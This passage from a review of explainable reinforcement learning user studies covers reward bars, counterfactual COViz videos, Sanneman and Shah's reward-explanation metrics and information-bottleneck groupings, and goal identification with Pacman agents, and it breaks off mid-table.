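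A better test of understanding would have people study the bars for some states, then predict what the car will do in a new state without bars, such as one where it must slow down to reach the right-hand lane. Anderson and colleagues used a similar prediction task, and the bars did not reliably improve performance. Bars clearly help people name an agent's priorities, but there is much less evidence that they help people apply that knowledge.

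### Why the two games gave different results

The researchers think HIGHLIGHTS didn't help in the driving game because the game allows only a limited range of behavior. If an agent does much the same thing all the time, random clips show it as well as carefully chosen ones do. Pacman can hunt ghosts, flee from them, or clear the maze, and a random clip may miss what sets one agent apart. How much a summary helps may therefore depend on how complex an agent's behavior can be. How well the bars suited the task can't explain this difference between the games, because HIGHLIGHTS also failed to help in the driving game when nobody saw bars.

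Another possible explanation is how the program picked its states. In the driving game, it chose states with the largest gap in value between the best and the worst move. Suppose Good Citizen would earn 8 points at every later step, with a discount factor of 0.9. Those future points are worth 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80. A crash would lose all of them, while leaving the right-hand lane for a moment would lose only a few. The largest gaps would then occur when another car is close, and clips of those moments would mostly show the car avoiding a collision, which all four agents had reason to do. In Pacman, the program compared the best move with the second-best and also left out states that looked alike. The games also differed in the number of clips and the bonus payments, so an experiment with only two games can't show which difference mattered.

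Septon and colleagues suggest that how useful reward bars are may depend on how well the reward function splits into parts that users understand. Their experiments could not test this, because speed, lane changes, pills and ghosts are easy to understand, and the bars helped in both games. A harder test would be an agent whose reward has parts that only its designer understands, such as the shaping rewards in Lunar Lander.

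## Adding videos of the action not taken, 2023

In the 2022 driving experiment, people saw either videos of the car or still images with reward bars, so nobody could watch a decision play out and also see the values behind it. A video of the car keeping its lane also didn't show whether it had passed up a chance to go faster. Amitai and colleagues addressed both problems with COViz (Counterfactual Outcome Visualization), which plays the path the agent took alongside the path it would have taken after a different choice. They tested it alone and together with reward bars.

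The method draws on research that found people usually explain things to each other by contrasting what happened with something that did not. Someone who asks why a car stayed in the right-hand lane probably wants to know why it didn't overtake. Amitai and colleagues regard reward bars as an answer to "why?" and their videos as an answer to "what if?". Viewers of the videos still have to infer the agent's preference from the two outcomes.

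### How COViz makes a clip

The program needs a trained agent and a simulator that it can rewind:

1. In each state the agent reaches, the program finds the actions with the highest and second-highest Q-values.
2. It forces the agent to take the second-best action, then lets it follow its usual policy. It records the path over seven steps.
3. It rewinds to the original state. The agent takes its preferred action and moves on to the next state, where the program starts again.
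4. After 200 simulated drives, the program pairs each state's alternative path with the path the agent really took.
5. It ranks the pairs and keeps the top four. No two clips may share more than five states.

In the finished video, the agent's car is green, and a red rectangle marks where it would have been. The rectangle starts around the car and moves away as the paths separate.

Amitai and colleagues chose the second-best action because it is the most likely alternative and often gives non-experts the most informative contrast. The program could also use the worst action or one the user picks. The length of seven steps is a compromise, because after fewer steps the two cars have hardly separated, and after many more the difference between them comes more from later events than from the choice itself.

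If a drive lasts 80 steps, the program simulates another 560 for the alternative paths, but it does this only once, before anyone watches the videos.

### Ranking decisions by where they lead

The program scores each state by comparing the ends of the two paths:

I(s) = |V(s_p) − V(s_q)|

Here s_p is the state the agent reaches seven steps after its own choice, and s_q is the state seven steps after the forced one. V is the value of a state, which Amitai and Amir define as the highest Q-value available there. They devised the formula to compare two different agents. Each agent may rate the other's move as much worse than its own, yet both may end up in similar positions a few steps later, neither worse off, as when one overtakes a car on the left and the other on the right. Comparing the states at the ends of the paths filters out such cases.

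Suppose an agent earns 8 points for every step in the right-hand lane and nothing else. On an open road in that lane, its expected total is 80, as in the earlier Good Citizen example with a discount factor of 0.9. Consider two decisions:

- In the first, the agent keeps its lane, and its second-best action is to move left. The forced car loses one step's points and then returns, so moving left has a Q-value of 0.9 × 80 = 72.
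- In the second, the agent keeps its speed, and its second-best action is to go faster. The forced car stays in the right-hand lane and earns the same points for seven steps. It ends up close behind a slower car, where the risk of a crash lowers its value to 65. The 15 points it has lost are seven steps away, so they lower the Q-value by only 15 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 7.2.

| Decision | Q-value of best action | Q-value of second-best action | Gap in Q-values | Value at end of agent's path | Value at end of forced path | COViz score |
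|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane or move left | 80 | 72 | 8 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Keep speed or go faster | 80 | 72.8 | 7.2 | 80 | 65 | 15 |

A program that sorted states by the gap between the two best Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS did in Pacman, would rank the first decision higher. Its video would show a car leaving its lane and coming straight back. COViz ranks the second decision higher.

Amitai and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried ranking states by gaps in Q-values. In states with large gaps, the agent had a strong incentive to return to its original path, so the two cars drove almost identically. They note that this depends on the environment, since in some games one wrong move cannot be undone.

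The formula has its own weakness, because it leaves out the points the agent earns along the way. The detour in the first decision loses 8 points but scores 0. A decision that gives up several steps of reward and then ends in the same place would also score 0, although it might reveal a lot about the agent's priorities. Forcing only one action makes the problem worse, because a car can easily correct a single move. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead.

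### Two studies with the same three agents

The researchers trained three driving agents with the same rewards as Good Citizen, Fast and Furious, and Dazed and Confused. Participants watched four scenarios for each agent and then judged which of two rewards that agent prioritized. They could go back to the explanations while answering. All participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and, on average, rated their knowledge of AI as low.

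In the first study, each participant saw one type of explanation for all three agents, which prevented them from learning from one type and applying it to another. Of the 147 people recruited, 115 remained after the removal of those who failed an attention check or finished too fast. In the second study, 49 of 50 participants remained. Each saw the three agents with three different explanations and then ranked the explanations, which allowed them to compare the types.

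| What participants saw | People in first study | Accuracy in first study | Accuracy in second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's behaviour, with no further explanation | 27 | 0.31 | Not tested |
| COViz videos | 30 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars for the chosen action | 31 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz videos, with bars for the chosen and second-best actions | 27 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Three types of reward make three pairs to compare for each agent, or nine across the three agents. If the survey asked about all nine, people with the combination got almost six right in the first study, and those with bars alone got about four.

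In both studies, the combination was significantly better than either the videos or the bars (p < .001 each time), and in the first it was also better than the summaries (p = .002). The videos and the bars did not differ significantly (p = .22 and p = .064).

### Guessing among three answers

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers people could choose from. A score of 0.45 is above chance with three options and below chance with two. The question that Amitai and colleagues quote names only two rewards, high speed and lane changes. They also write that some explanations in a later test were less useful than a coin toss, which seems to imply two options.

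The evidence for three answer options is stronger. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023) write in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, a short early report on the method, that participants could also judge the agent indifferent between the two rewards. The 2022 survey by Septon and colleagues offered the same third answer, worded as caring about "both the same". Amitai and colleagues describe the scores for videos alone and bars alone as better than random, which is true only if chance is one in three.

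On that reading, people who saw only summaries did no better than guessing (0.31), while videos or reward bars alone raised accuracy to about 10 percentage points above chance. The gain from the bars is small, given that they show the agent's expected rewards in numbers. This makes it less likely that they simply give away the answer, at least when they cover a single action.

The third option, "indifferent", may have lowered people's scores. None of the three agents had equal values for any two rewards, so if the researchers scored answers by the reward numbers, "indifferent" was never correct. Someone who ruled it out and guessed between the other two options would average 0.5, more than people scored with bars alone or videos alone.

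### The hardest agent

According to Amitai and colleagues, the combination helped most with Agent 1. They call this agent tricky because its top two preferences, changing lanes and then driving in the right-hand lane, can be satisfied by the same move. A car that moves into the right-hand lane earns points for both, so an ordinary clip of that move fits either order of preference. With the alternative path shown, the viewer can see the car leave the right-hand lane while the red rectangle stays in it, which shows that the agent gave up the reward for the right-hand lane to earn the one for changing lanes.

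However, the description does not match the rewards the researchers list. Agent 1 earned 8 points for the right-hand lane and 3 for changing lanes, while Agent 3 earned 8 for changing lanes and 5 for the right-hand lane. The researchers may have mixed up the labels, or Agent 1 may have learned to put lane changes first despite its rewards. In the second case, an answer key based on the reward numbers would be wrong for Agent 1.

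### When the clips are uninformative

All participants saw the same four scenarios for a given agent, so the main results depend on just 12 decisions. To test how much the choice of scenarios mattered, the researchers repeated the first study with states drawn at random from the agent's drives, including moments when little was at stake.

When the random states were informative, all three explanations helped, with no significant difference between them. When the states were less informative, only the combination helped people do better than guessing. This may be because people can see a clear trade-off in either display, but in a less informative state each display gives only a weak clue, so they need both.

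This makes the benefit of combining conditional even within one game. It is also hard to reconcile with the main study, where the program picked the decisions whose outcomes differed most and a single display still did much worse. A wide gap between the end states may not make a decision easy to interpret, or the repeat study may have had too few people to detect a real difference on the informative states.

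### Why combining helped here and not in 2022

In 2022, adding HIGHLIGHTS to reward bars produced no detectable gain over bars with random states. In 2023, adding COViz to reward bars raised accuracy from 0.45 to 0.64 in the same driving game, with the same rewards and similar group sizes. The two results conflict less than they seem to because the studies added different kinds of explanation to the bars.

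In 2022, HIGHLIGHTS only selected the still images that appeared with the bars. The 2023 combination also showed people what happens on the road after each of two choices, which the bars don't show. One participant said the graphs showed how the agent is rewarded and the videos showed the results of those rewards.

A second difference makes the 2023 gain harder to interpret. The group with bars alone saw them only for the action the agent chose, but the group with the combination also saw them for the rejected action. Suppose Fast and Furious speeds up, expecting 30 points from speed, 35 from lane changes and 5 from the right-hand lane. Someone who sees only these bars would conclude that it cares most about lane changes. If it expected 15, 45 and 5 from the rejected action, adding those bars would reverse that impression without any video, by showing that the agent gave up 10 lane-change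 points to gain 15 for speed.

The improvement from 0.45 to 0.64 therefore combines the effects of the videos and the extra bars. The 2022 experiment gives some reason to think the extra bars mattered. Its driving charts covered all five possible moves, and *GANterfactual-RL* reports that people with the 2022 reward bars were about 60% accurate, close to the result for the 2023 combination. This comparison is loose, since the 2022 participants also saw more scenarios and a fourth, simpler driving agent. A group with bars for both actions and no video would have separated the two effects, but neither study included one.

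The comparison with videos alone is also affected, because the combination added a full set of bars for two actions. It beat videos alone by 0.22 in the first study and 0.23 in the second. This is good evidence that adding bars to videos helps, but the evidence that adding videos to bars helps is weaker.

The order of the displays may also have biased the second study. Participants saw the videos and the bars in random order but always saw the combination last, because the researchers thought it natural to introduce each part first. By then, participants had practised the task twice and knew how to read both displays. But the combination scored almost the same in the first study, where nobody saw more than one type, as in the second (0.64 against 0.63), so practice probably explains little of its lead.

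Amitai and colleagues tested only the driving game. They argue that reward bars and methods similar to COViz have already worked in other environments, but this does not show that the combination would. HIGHLIGHTS helped people in Pacman in 2022 but not in the driving game. A video of a rejected move might also be more revealing in Pacman, where a wrong turn near a ghost is hard to undo.

### The explanation people liked least

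After the second study, 28 of the 49 participants (57%) ranked the videos first, and 26 (53%) ranked the combination last. The videos had led to the lowest accuracy of the three and the combination to the highest.

Participants' opinions differed. One found video "always easy for me to comprehend", and another called the graph more efficient. One wrote that the combination was "too confusing for me", while another found the separate explanations much more confusing.

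Amitai and colleagues suspect mental overload but did not report a measure of workload, so this remains a guess. Anderson and colleagues had also suggested overload for some predictions in their tank game. Fatigue is another possible cause, because the combination always came last and contained the most to read. Amitai and colleagues propose revealing the information in stages and letting users control how much they see at once.

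The ratings after each task did not show which explanation was better either. In the first study, average satisfaction was 5.4 out of 7 for summaries, 5.29 for the combination, 5.06 for bars and 4.9 for videos. None of these differences was significant, but the people who did no better than guessing were at least as satisfied as everyone else. Average confidence in that study was nearly the same with videos (4.04 out of 5) and the combination (4.03), although accuracy was 0.42 with videos and 0.64 with the combination.

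These results go against the hypothesis of Hoffman and colleagues that satisfying explanations lead to good mental models. They also create a problem for developers who let users choose their own explanation. Most people in the second study would have picked the videos over a combination, even though they answered 40% of the questions correctly with the videos and 63% with the combination.

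## How much of the reward function to show, 2021–2023

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured workload alongside understanding, which Amitai and colleagues had not done. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), they proposed comparing a broad set of explanations across domains of varying complexity, to learn which explanations work in which domains (environments together with the tasks people do in them).

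They were interested in robots that learn what a person wants by interacting with that person. Suppose a cleaning robot has learned from its owner's corrections that spills matter more than crumbs, but has learned nothing about pet hair. An owner who can see this gap can teach the robot about hair next. The explanation therefore has to convey the robot's reward function. Septon and colleagues instead tested what people knew about a trained agent's preferences.

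### Explaining by features or by behaviour

Sanneman and Shah limited their plan to linear reward functions, which add up separate contributions:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)

Each φ is a *feature*, something the agent can measure in state *s*, and each *w* is the weight on that feature. For the corridor robot, the features are whether it has reached a crumb and whether it has reached a spill, and the weights are 1 and 5.

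Some explanations describe the features and weights of the agent's reward function. The most complete shows the whole function, listing every feature with its weight. An *abstraction* shows less by grouping related features. For example, it might summarize a cleaning robot's 12 features, from dust to spilt coffee, as "dry dirt 1, wet dirt 5". The owner has two numbers to remember instead of 12, but can't tell whether coffee counts for more than water.

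The other family of explanations shows the agent's behaviour and leaves people to work out the reward weights. It includes policy summaries and Lee and colleagues' demonstrations. Reward bars, another existing way to explain rewards, show expected future points instead of the weights.

The plan also set out four dimensions of domain complexity. The experiments collected in Sanneman's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*, varied the number of features in the reward function, the number of tasks people had to do at once, and the number of agents that shared the work.

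### Four tests of what people know

Sanneman and Shah proposed four measures of how well a person understands a reward function. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as a route through a building.

| Measure | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Free response | Writes down the features and which ones matter more |
| Feature selection | Picks features from a list |
| Choice between trajectories | Chooses the trajectory that is better under the agent's reward function |
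| Best demonstration | Carries out the task as well as possible under the agent's reward function |

Suppose the agent values A over B and B over C. There are six things to know: the three features, and the three comparisons A over B, A over C and B over C. A free response that names A, B and "A over B" scores 3/6, or 0.5.

In later experiments, the researchers asked people to put a given set of features in order and scored only the comparisons. They called this *feature ranking*:

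FR = |W_H ∩ W_GT| / |W_H ∪ W_GT|

W_H is the set of comparisons the person made and W_GT is the set of true ones. The score is the number of comparisons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Someone who answers "B, A, C" has two comparisons right and one wrong. The two sets together contain four different comparisons, so the score is 2/4. Someone who gave only the two correct comparisons would score 2/3, so a wrong comparison lowers the score more than a missing one.

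For the best demonstration, the original score is the reward of the person's trajectory divided by the reward of the best possible one. A demonstration worth 15 points where the best is worth 20 scores 0.75. This ratio breaks down when rewards can be negative. If the best possible route loses 4 points and the person's route loses 8, the ratio is 2, as if the worse route were twice as good. The later version avoids this by using the worst possible route as well:

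BD = 1 − (R_best − R_person) / (R_best − R_worst)

If the worst route in the first example earns 0, the score is still 0.75. If it earns 10, the score falls to 0.5, because the person's route is halfway between the worst and the best.

Asking people to rank the weights shows whether they know the order, but not whether they know the sizes. Suppose the corridor robot's owner thinks a spill is worth 2 points instead of 5. The owner still ranks spills above crumbs and gets a perfect score. But at that value, with a discount factor of 0.9, stepping left would be worth 2.31 and stepping right 2.15, so the owner would expect the robot to go for the crumb, when it actually goes for the spill.

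Researchers can also use such measures in the opposite direction, to check whether an agent's reward function matches what a person wants. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure for this purpose, intended for reward designers.

### Knowing the rewards and knowing the behaviour

Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, tested whether the four measures capture the same kind of understanding. They gave the tests to people and ran a factor analysis, which groups scores that tend to rise and fall together. If all four tests measured one kind of understanding, their scores should form a single group.

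The analysis found two components. *Feature alignment* is how similar a person's features and weights are to the agent's, and *policy alignment* is how similar the resulting behaviour is. The behaviour-based scores were weaker indicators of their component than the feature-based scores were of theirs. This is probably because a person who knows the reward function still has to work out the best course of action in a given environment, which adds difficulty and room for error.

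This distinction helps explain earlier results. In Anderson and colleagues' tank game, the group that described the agent best was not reliably better at predicting its moves. In the driving game, reward bars helped with preference ranking, which is much closer to feature alignment. An explanation can succeed on one component and fail on the other, so researchers who use only one kind of test may recommend different explanations depending on which test they choose.

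### The whole reward function or grouped features

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reported the comparison planned earlier. Participants received different types of explanation for reward functions with different numbers of features. When a reward function had more features, participants reported a higher workload and understood the function less well.

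Direct information about the reward function was effective at every level of complexity. This fits Kulesza and colleagues' argument for complete explanations. But full or nearly full information came with a higher workload.

Abstractions supported understanding better than every other type of explanation except direct information. When there were many features, abstractions also reduced workload, and participants rated them higher. If users have time to study a list of weights, a developer could show them the whole reward function. If they have to monitor something else at the same time, grouped features may be better, even though users will learn somewhat less.

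Some of the success of direct information may come from how it was tested. Someone who has just read "spills 5, crumbs 1" can repeat it in a free response without thinking about what the robot will do. The same objection applies to reward bars in the 2022 driving game. The objection is weaker for tests based on behaviour, where people have to work out what the weights imply for a particular route.

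Sanneman's thesis extended the experiments to people who were juggling several tasks when they received the explanation, and to teams of agents. It reports that in all the experiments, complete information helped people understand the reward function but added to their workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, though how well they worked depended on whether the groups suited the domain, the situation and the user. For example, "dry dirt" and "wet dirt" are useful groups for someone choosing a mop, but less so for someone worried about stains.

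Participants rated scenarios with more agents more favourably than scenarios with fewer. Sanneman suggests that simple, separate plans for many agents may be easier to interpret than complicated plans for a few. For example, three robots that each clean one room may be easier to follow than one robot that moves between three rooms as priorities change. However, these ratings are self-reported, and in Amitai and colleagues' experiments such ratings were a poor guide to accuracy.

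### Grouping features automatically

In the 2022 experiments, people had grouped the features by hand. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, looked for a way to produce the groups automatically and to set how detailed they should be. They used the *information bottleneck*, a method from information theory that compresses data while keeping what is useful for predicting something else. It chooses the grouping that maximizes

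I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

- X is what the explanation has to describe, such as the type of dirt.
- Y is the reward.
- Z is the group to which the explanation assigns each X.
- I(X;Z), the *complexity*, is how much the group reveals about X, in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.
- I(Y;Z), the *informativeness*, is how much the group reveals about the reward, also in bits.
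- β sets the price of complexity.

Suppose a robot meets four types of dirt equally often. Crumbs and dust earn 1 point each, and spills and mud earn 5 each. With β at 0.5, four possible groupings compare as follows:

| Grouping | Complexity | Informativeness | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crumbs with dust, spills with mud | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Crumbs with spills, dust with mud | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
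| Every type separate | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The best grouping puts types with the same reward together. Separating all four types adds one bit of complexity but gives no more information about the reward. If β were greater than 1, even this two-group split would score below 0, and the method would put everything into one group. If β were 0, added detail would not lower the score, and four separate types would do as well as two groups. A developer can vary β to get a series of explanations from the crudest to the most detailed.

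Informativeness has a drawback as a measure of quality because it treats all errors alike. Suppose dust now earns 2 points and mud 6, so all four rewards differ. Grouping crumbs with dust and spills with mud gives one bit of information about the reward. Grouping crumbs with mud and dust with spills also gives one bit, although it puts the smallest reward with the largest.

Sanneman and colleagues therefore rated explanations by *reward distortion*, the average squared error of the best guess someone could make at each reward knowing only its group. For the sensible grouping, the best guesses are 1.5 and 5.5, each off by 0.5, so the distortion is 0.25. For the other grouping, the best guess is 3.5 for every type of dirt, and the distortion is 4.25.

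They expected people to understand the reward function less well as distortion rose, and to report more workload as complexity rose. If both were true, a developer could estimate how an explanation would affect people before showing it to anyone.

### Heat maps of grids and colours

One experiment used a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and +1. The task was to travel from a start square to a goal square and collect as much reward as possible. In one version, a single square was worth +1, and rewards fell with the number of steps from it. In the other, rewards were random, so the rewards of neighbouring squares were unrelated.

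Participants saw the rewards as a heat map in which the program had merged the squares into one to eight groups. To separate the effect of distortion from that of complexity, the researchers also made maps that grouped the squares by column or by row, which were as complex as the program's maps but much less accurate. Three ways of grouping and five levels of complexity gave 15 possible maps for each version of the grid.

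The other experiment replaced the squares with colours. The reward rose with the amount of blue in each colour, either smoothly or through eight bands with rewards set by hand. Misleading maps grouped the colours by the amount of red. Participants then planned a route through a separate grid of coloured samples to collect the most valuable ones.

The researchers recruited people through the website Prolific. They excluded six of the 51 people who completed the survey in the grid experiment and two of the 47 in the colour experiment, leaving 45 in each. Each person saw one heat map for each version of the reward, ranked some of the squares or colours, planned a route, and answered the Task Load Index. With 45 people and 15 maps, only about three people saw each map in each version, so the results can show trends across maps but little about any single one.

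The table gives Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another.

| Task | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, rewards fall with distance | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = .13) |
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth rewards | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (p = .06) |
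| Colours, rewards in bands | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (p = .11) |

The correlations without a p-value were all significant at p < .001. More accurate explanations went with better rankings in all four tasks. The link between complexity and workload is less certain, since only one of its four correlations was significant. The link became significant in both experiments when the researchers analysed the two versions together and accounted for some people always reporting more effort than others.

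The correlation of −0.97 is surprisingly strong for human answers, and the heat map may explain part of it. A person can rank two squares by comparing their colours on the map, without forming any idea of the reward function. If the map puts both squares in one group, nobody can tell from it which is better. The ranking score may therefore mostly measure how much of the answer the map showed. The scores were also low in absolute terms. The researchers' fitted line for the grids predicts a feature ranking score of only 0.35 at zero distortion, although a perfect ranking scores 1.

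Planning a route better tests whether people can use what they have seen. In the grids, the fitted line predicts a nearly perfect route at zero distortion and a score of about 0.58 at a distortion of 0.2. In the colour experiment, distortion and route score had no reliable relationship.

The same algorithm, with the same scoring, produced explanations that helped people plan in the grid experiment but not reliably in the colour experiment. Sanneman and colleagues offer two reasons. Some people guessed the best route through the coloured samples even when their map was useless. Also, the heat map in the grid experiment covered the squares people had to cross, while in the colour experiment they had to look up each sample's colour on a separate map. Anderson and colleagues had similar suspicions about the placement of their reward bars.

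The researchers also saw some evidence that smooth rewards are easier to explain in groups than irregular ones. Correlations with feature ranking were stronger for smooth rewards, clearly in the grids (−0.97 against −0.83) and slightly for the colours (−0.47 against −0.40).

### Setting a limit on workload

Sanneman and colleagues suggest that a developer could decide how much workload is acceptable, find the complexity that corresponds to it, and then choose the explanation with the least distortion at that complexity. Their fitted lines make this possible to try:

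- Grids: workload = 79.8 + 33.5 × complexity
- Colours: workload = 156.2 + 39.4 × complexity

If a developer sets the limit at 130 on the researchers' workload scale, an explanation in the grids can contain (130 − 79.8) / 33.5 = 1.5 bits, or about three groups of similar size. In the colour task, no explanation would meet the limit, because the line predicts a workload of 156 even for a map with a single group, which contains no information.

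Each extra bit of explanation raised workload by about the same amount in both domains, but the colour task was much more demanding to begin with. Its starting workload was 76 points higher, which is more than the effect of two bits of explanation in the grids. A developer would therefore have to measure the workload of each new task before using this procedure. Simplifying the task or layout might also reduce effort more than shortening the explanation.

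The linear trends may not hold at the extremes. In the published version of the paper, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024) point out that simplifying an explanation too far may make it harder to interpret, which would raise workload again. They also warn that designers might prefer detailed, demanding explanations that users find too difficult.

### What a list of weights leaves out

Direct information about the reward function comes closer to working everywhere than any other explanation in this line of research. It was effective for every number of features tested in the 2022 experiments, but it depends on conditions that many reinforcement learning agents do not meet.

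The reward function must be a sum of features that people can read. "Spills 5, crumbs 1" is easy to understand, but the shaping rewards in Lunar Lander need some explanation. If a neural network computes the reward from camera images, its weights mean nothing to a reader. The information bottleneck does not need a list of weights and could group images by the reward the network assigns to them, but someone would still have to find a readable way to show each group. Sanneman and colleagues note that their exact method may be too slow for large domains and suggest approximate versions.

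In both heat map experiments, the researchers generated the explanations from the true reward function. A designer who wrote that function could do the same, but an outsider who can only watch the agent would have to estimate it first, and any errors would add to the distortion.

A person who knows the correct weights may still be wrong about what the agent prefers, as in the examples of the cleaning robot in the room full of crumbs and Septon and colleagues' Normal Pill agent. Unlike a list of weights, reward bars reflect how often each reward is available and how long it takes to reach, provided the agent's estimates are accurate.

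Direct display therefore better suits Sanneman and Shah's original purpose, which was to help a person find and correct what a robot has misunderstood, because that person needs to know the weights. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a way to measure whether an explanation achieves this. Participants teach a real robot arm by demonstration. In one condition, they first receive an explanation that names the features the robot is unsure about. In another, they first watch the robot act on what it has learned so far. The researchers then train a new reward function on each person's demonstrations and check how well the trajectories it selects score under the true one. An explanation does well on this test only if it changes what people teach, so participants can't succeed by copying weights from a screen.

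## Asking users to name the agent's goal, 2025

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning), Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can work out an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. Lists of weights, by contrast, show people the reward function directly. The researchers trained four Pacman agents with different reward functions. In the test, which they call *goal identification*, they showed people one moment of an agent's play with an explanation of its decision, and asked them to pick the agent's goal from a list of four.

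The test imitates the task developers face when an agent behaves oddly and they need to work out its goal. Knowing its next move is of limited help, because an agent may make thousands of moves on the way to its goal. Gyevnar and Towers, who had outlined the test earlier that year, point out that it is easy to score and robust to changes in the environment. However, researchers have to write several reward functions, describe each one in words and train an agent for each.

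In Septon and colleagues' preference ranking task, users judged which of two reward components an agent prioritized, if either. Towers and colleagues wrongly describe that task as choosing the better of two agents. In their own test, users identify the agent's overall goal. None of the four goals sets one type of reward against another, so the test cannot show whether users know what an agent does when two rewards conflict.

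### Four Pacman agents and their goals

| Goal | Reward | How often it comes | Play that earns the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots (the "normal pills" of 2022) | +1 for each dot | Every 2 to 3 steps | Clear the maze and avoid ghosts |
| Eat power pills and ghosts | +1 for each power pill or blue ghost | Every 20 to 30 steps | Eat a power pill, then chase the blue ghosts |
| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive | Every step | Keep away from ghosts |
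| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive | Every step | Run into a ghost as soon as possible |

The researchers included the last goal because no sensible player would have it. People may read sensible intentions into whatever an agent does, but a developer has to recognize when an agent's behaviour makes no sense.

The study used 20 moments of play, five from each agent. Towers's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, gives a longer account of the study and explains how a program chose the moments. Picking states by importance alone, as HIGHLIGHTS does, produced moments that looked much alike, so the program multiplied each state's importance by its distance from the states it had already picked. This lowered the average importance from 0.476 to 0.408 but raised the average distance from 0.162 to 0.296.

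### How the four explanations worked

The first explanation was a video clip from the agent's past play, showing what it did after a moment similar to the current one. To find that moment, the program compressed the activity of the agent's network at each moment into 16 numbers and compared those numbers.

The second was a forecast of rewards. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, had found a way to split a Q-value by time instead of by type of reward. In their example, a drone can fly down to four coins worth 1 point each or up to a treasure chest worth 4 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the forecasts are:

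| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

The Q-values alone show that the drone prefers to fly down. The forecasts explain this preference by showing that both routes bring 4 points before discounting, but the coins arrive sooner.

To learn such forecasts, the network needs one output for each of the next several steps and a last output for all later steps. The first output learns from the reward the agent has just received. Each of the others learns from the output before it, computed for the next state and multiplied by the discount factor, because a reward four steps away now will be three steps away after the next move. The last output also learns from the next state's last output.

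The forecast in the survey covered 40 steps. People saw a chart of the expected rewards and a short summary that the language model GPT-4o wrote from the numbers. One summary in the thesis gives expected rewards of 0.78 in five steps and 0.62 in eight steps.

The other two explanations covered only the agent's next move. One was a saliency map, made with the method from *Explain Your Move* (2019), which aims to mark the features that matter specifically to the chosen action. The other was a sentence naming the move, such as "right". To infer the goal from that sentence, a person has to imagine how each of the four agents would play.

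The researchers recruited 100 people in North America and the UK through Prolific and paid them £5 each. Everyone saw all four types of explanation in random order, with an introduction and four questions for each type. Combining the 20 moments, four goals and four types of explanation gave 320 different questions, and five people answered each one. The researchers did not tell participants whether their answers were right.

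### Which goals people recognized

A blind guess is right a quarter of the time. The table gives the share of correct answers, overall and for each goal.

| Explanation | All goals | Eat dots | Power pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar moment | 53.0% | 41% | 69% | 58% | 44% |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 31% | 31% | 27% | 51% |
| Next move in a sentence | 28.7% | 25% | 18% | 46% | 26% |
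| Saliency map | 22.5% | 27% | 21% | 27% | 16% |

The figure for each goal comes from about 100 answers. If everyone had guessed at random, about 95% of such figures would fall between 17% and 33%. Only the video scored above that range for every goal.

Individual scores follow the same pattern. By guessing, about 68 of 100 people would get at least one of four questions right, and about five would get three or more. The corresponding figures were 67 and five with saliency maps, 72 and eight with the next move, 87 and nine with the forecast, and 91 and 44 with the video.

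Users' accuracy with the video ranged from 40.5% for the dot eater to 69.3% for the agent that ate power pills and ghosts. Most errors involved goals that lead to similar play. Users mistook the dot eater for a ghost hunter in 46 answers and recognized it in 41. They also mistook the lose-a-life agent for a hunter in 28 answers, perhaps because a Pacman trying to get caught moves much like one chasing ghosts.

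No participant in the study saw an ordinary clip of the agent playing on from the current moment, so it is unclear how much searching for a similar moment adds to watching the agent.

The reward forecast mainly helped users identify one goal, losing a life. Only the agent with that goal expects negative rewards, so anyone who noticed the minus signs could name its goal, and about half the answers did. People seldom chose this goal for other agents. They chose "lose a life" 75 times after reading a forecast, and 51 of those answers were correct.

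The other three agents all expect positive rewards, but the rewards differ in size and timing. A survivor's forecast is a steady 0.5, a dot eater's has a peak every few steps, and a hunter's has a peak or two in the whole chart. Someone who knew this could tell the agents apart, but users' answers were close to chance. They took the survivor for a dot eater in 42 answers and recognized it in 27. Towers suggests that users lacked the technical knowledge to connect a pattern of rewards with a goal. If the list had contained another goal with positive rewards instead of "lose a life", users shown the forecast might have done little better than chance overall.

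With the next-move sentence, people identified the survivor's goal correctly 46% of the time, but much of this comes from a bias toward answering "survive". They gave that answer 144 times out of 400 (36%) across all the agents, and someone guessing "survive" at that rate without any information would be right about the survivor 36% of the time. The sentence also gave people little information, because at nine of the 20 moments agents with different goals would have made the same move.

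### Why the saliency maps misled people

With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal:

| Actual goal | Most popular answer | Correct answers |
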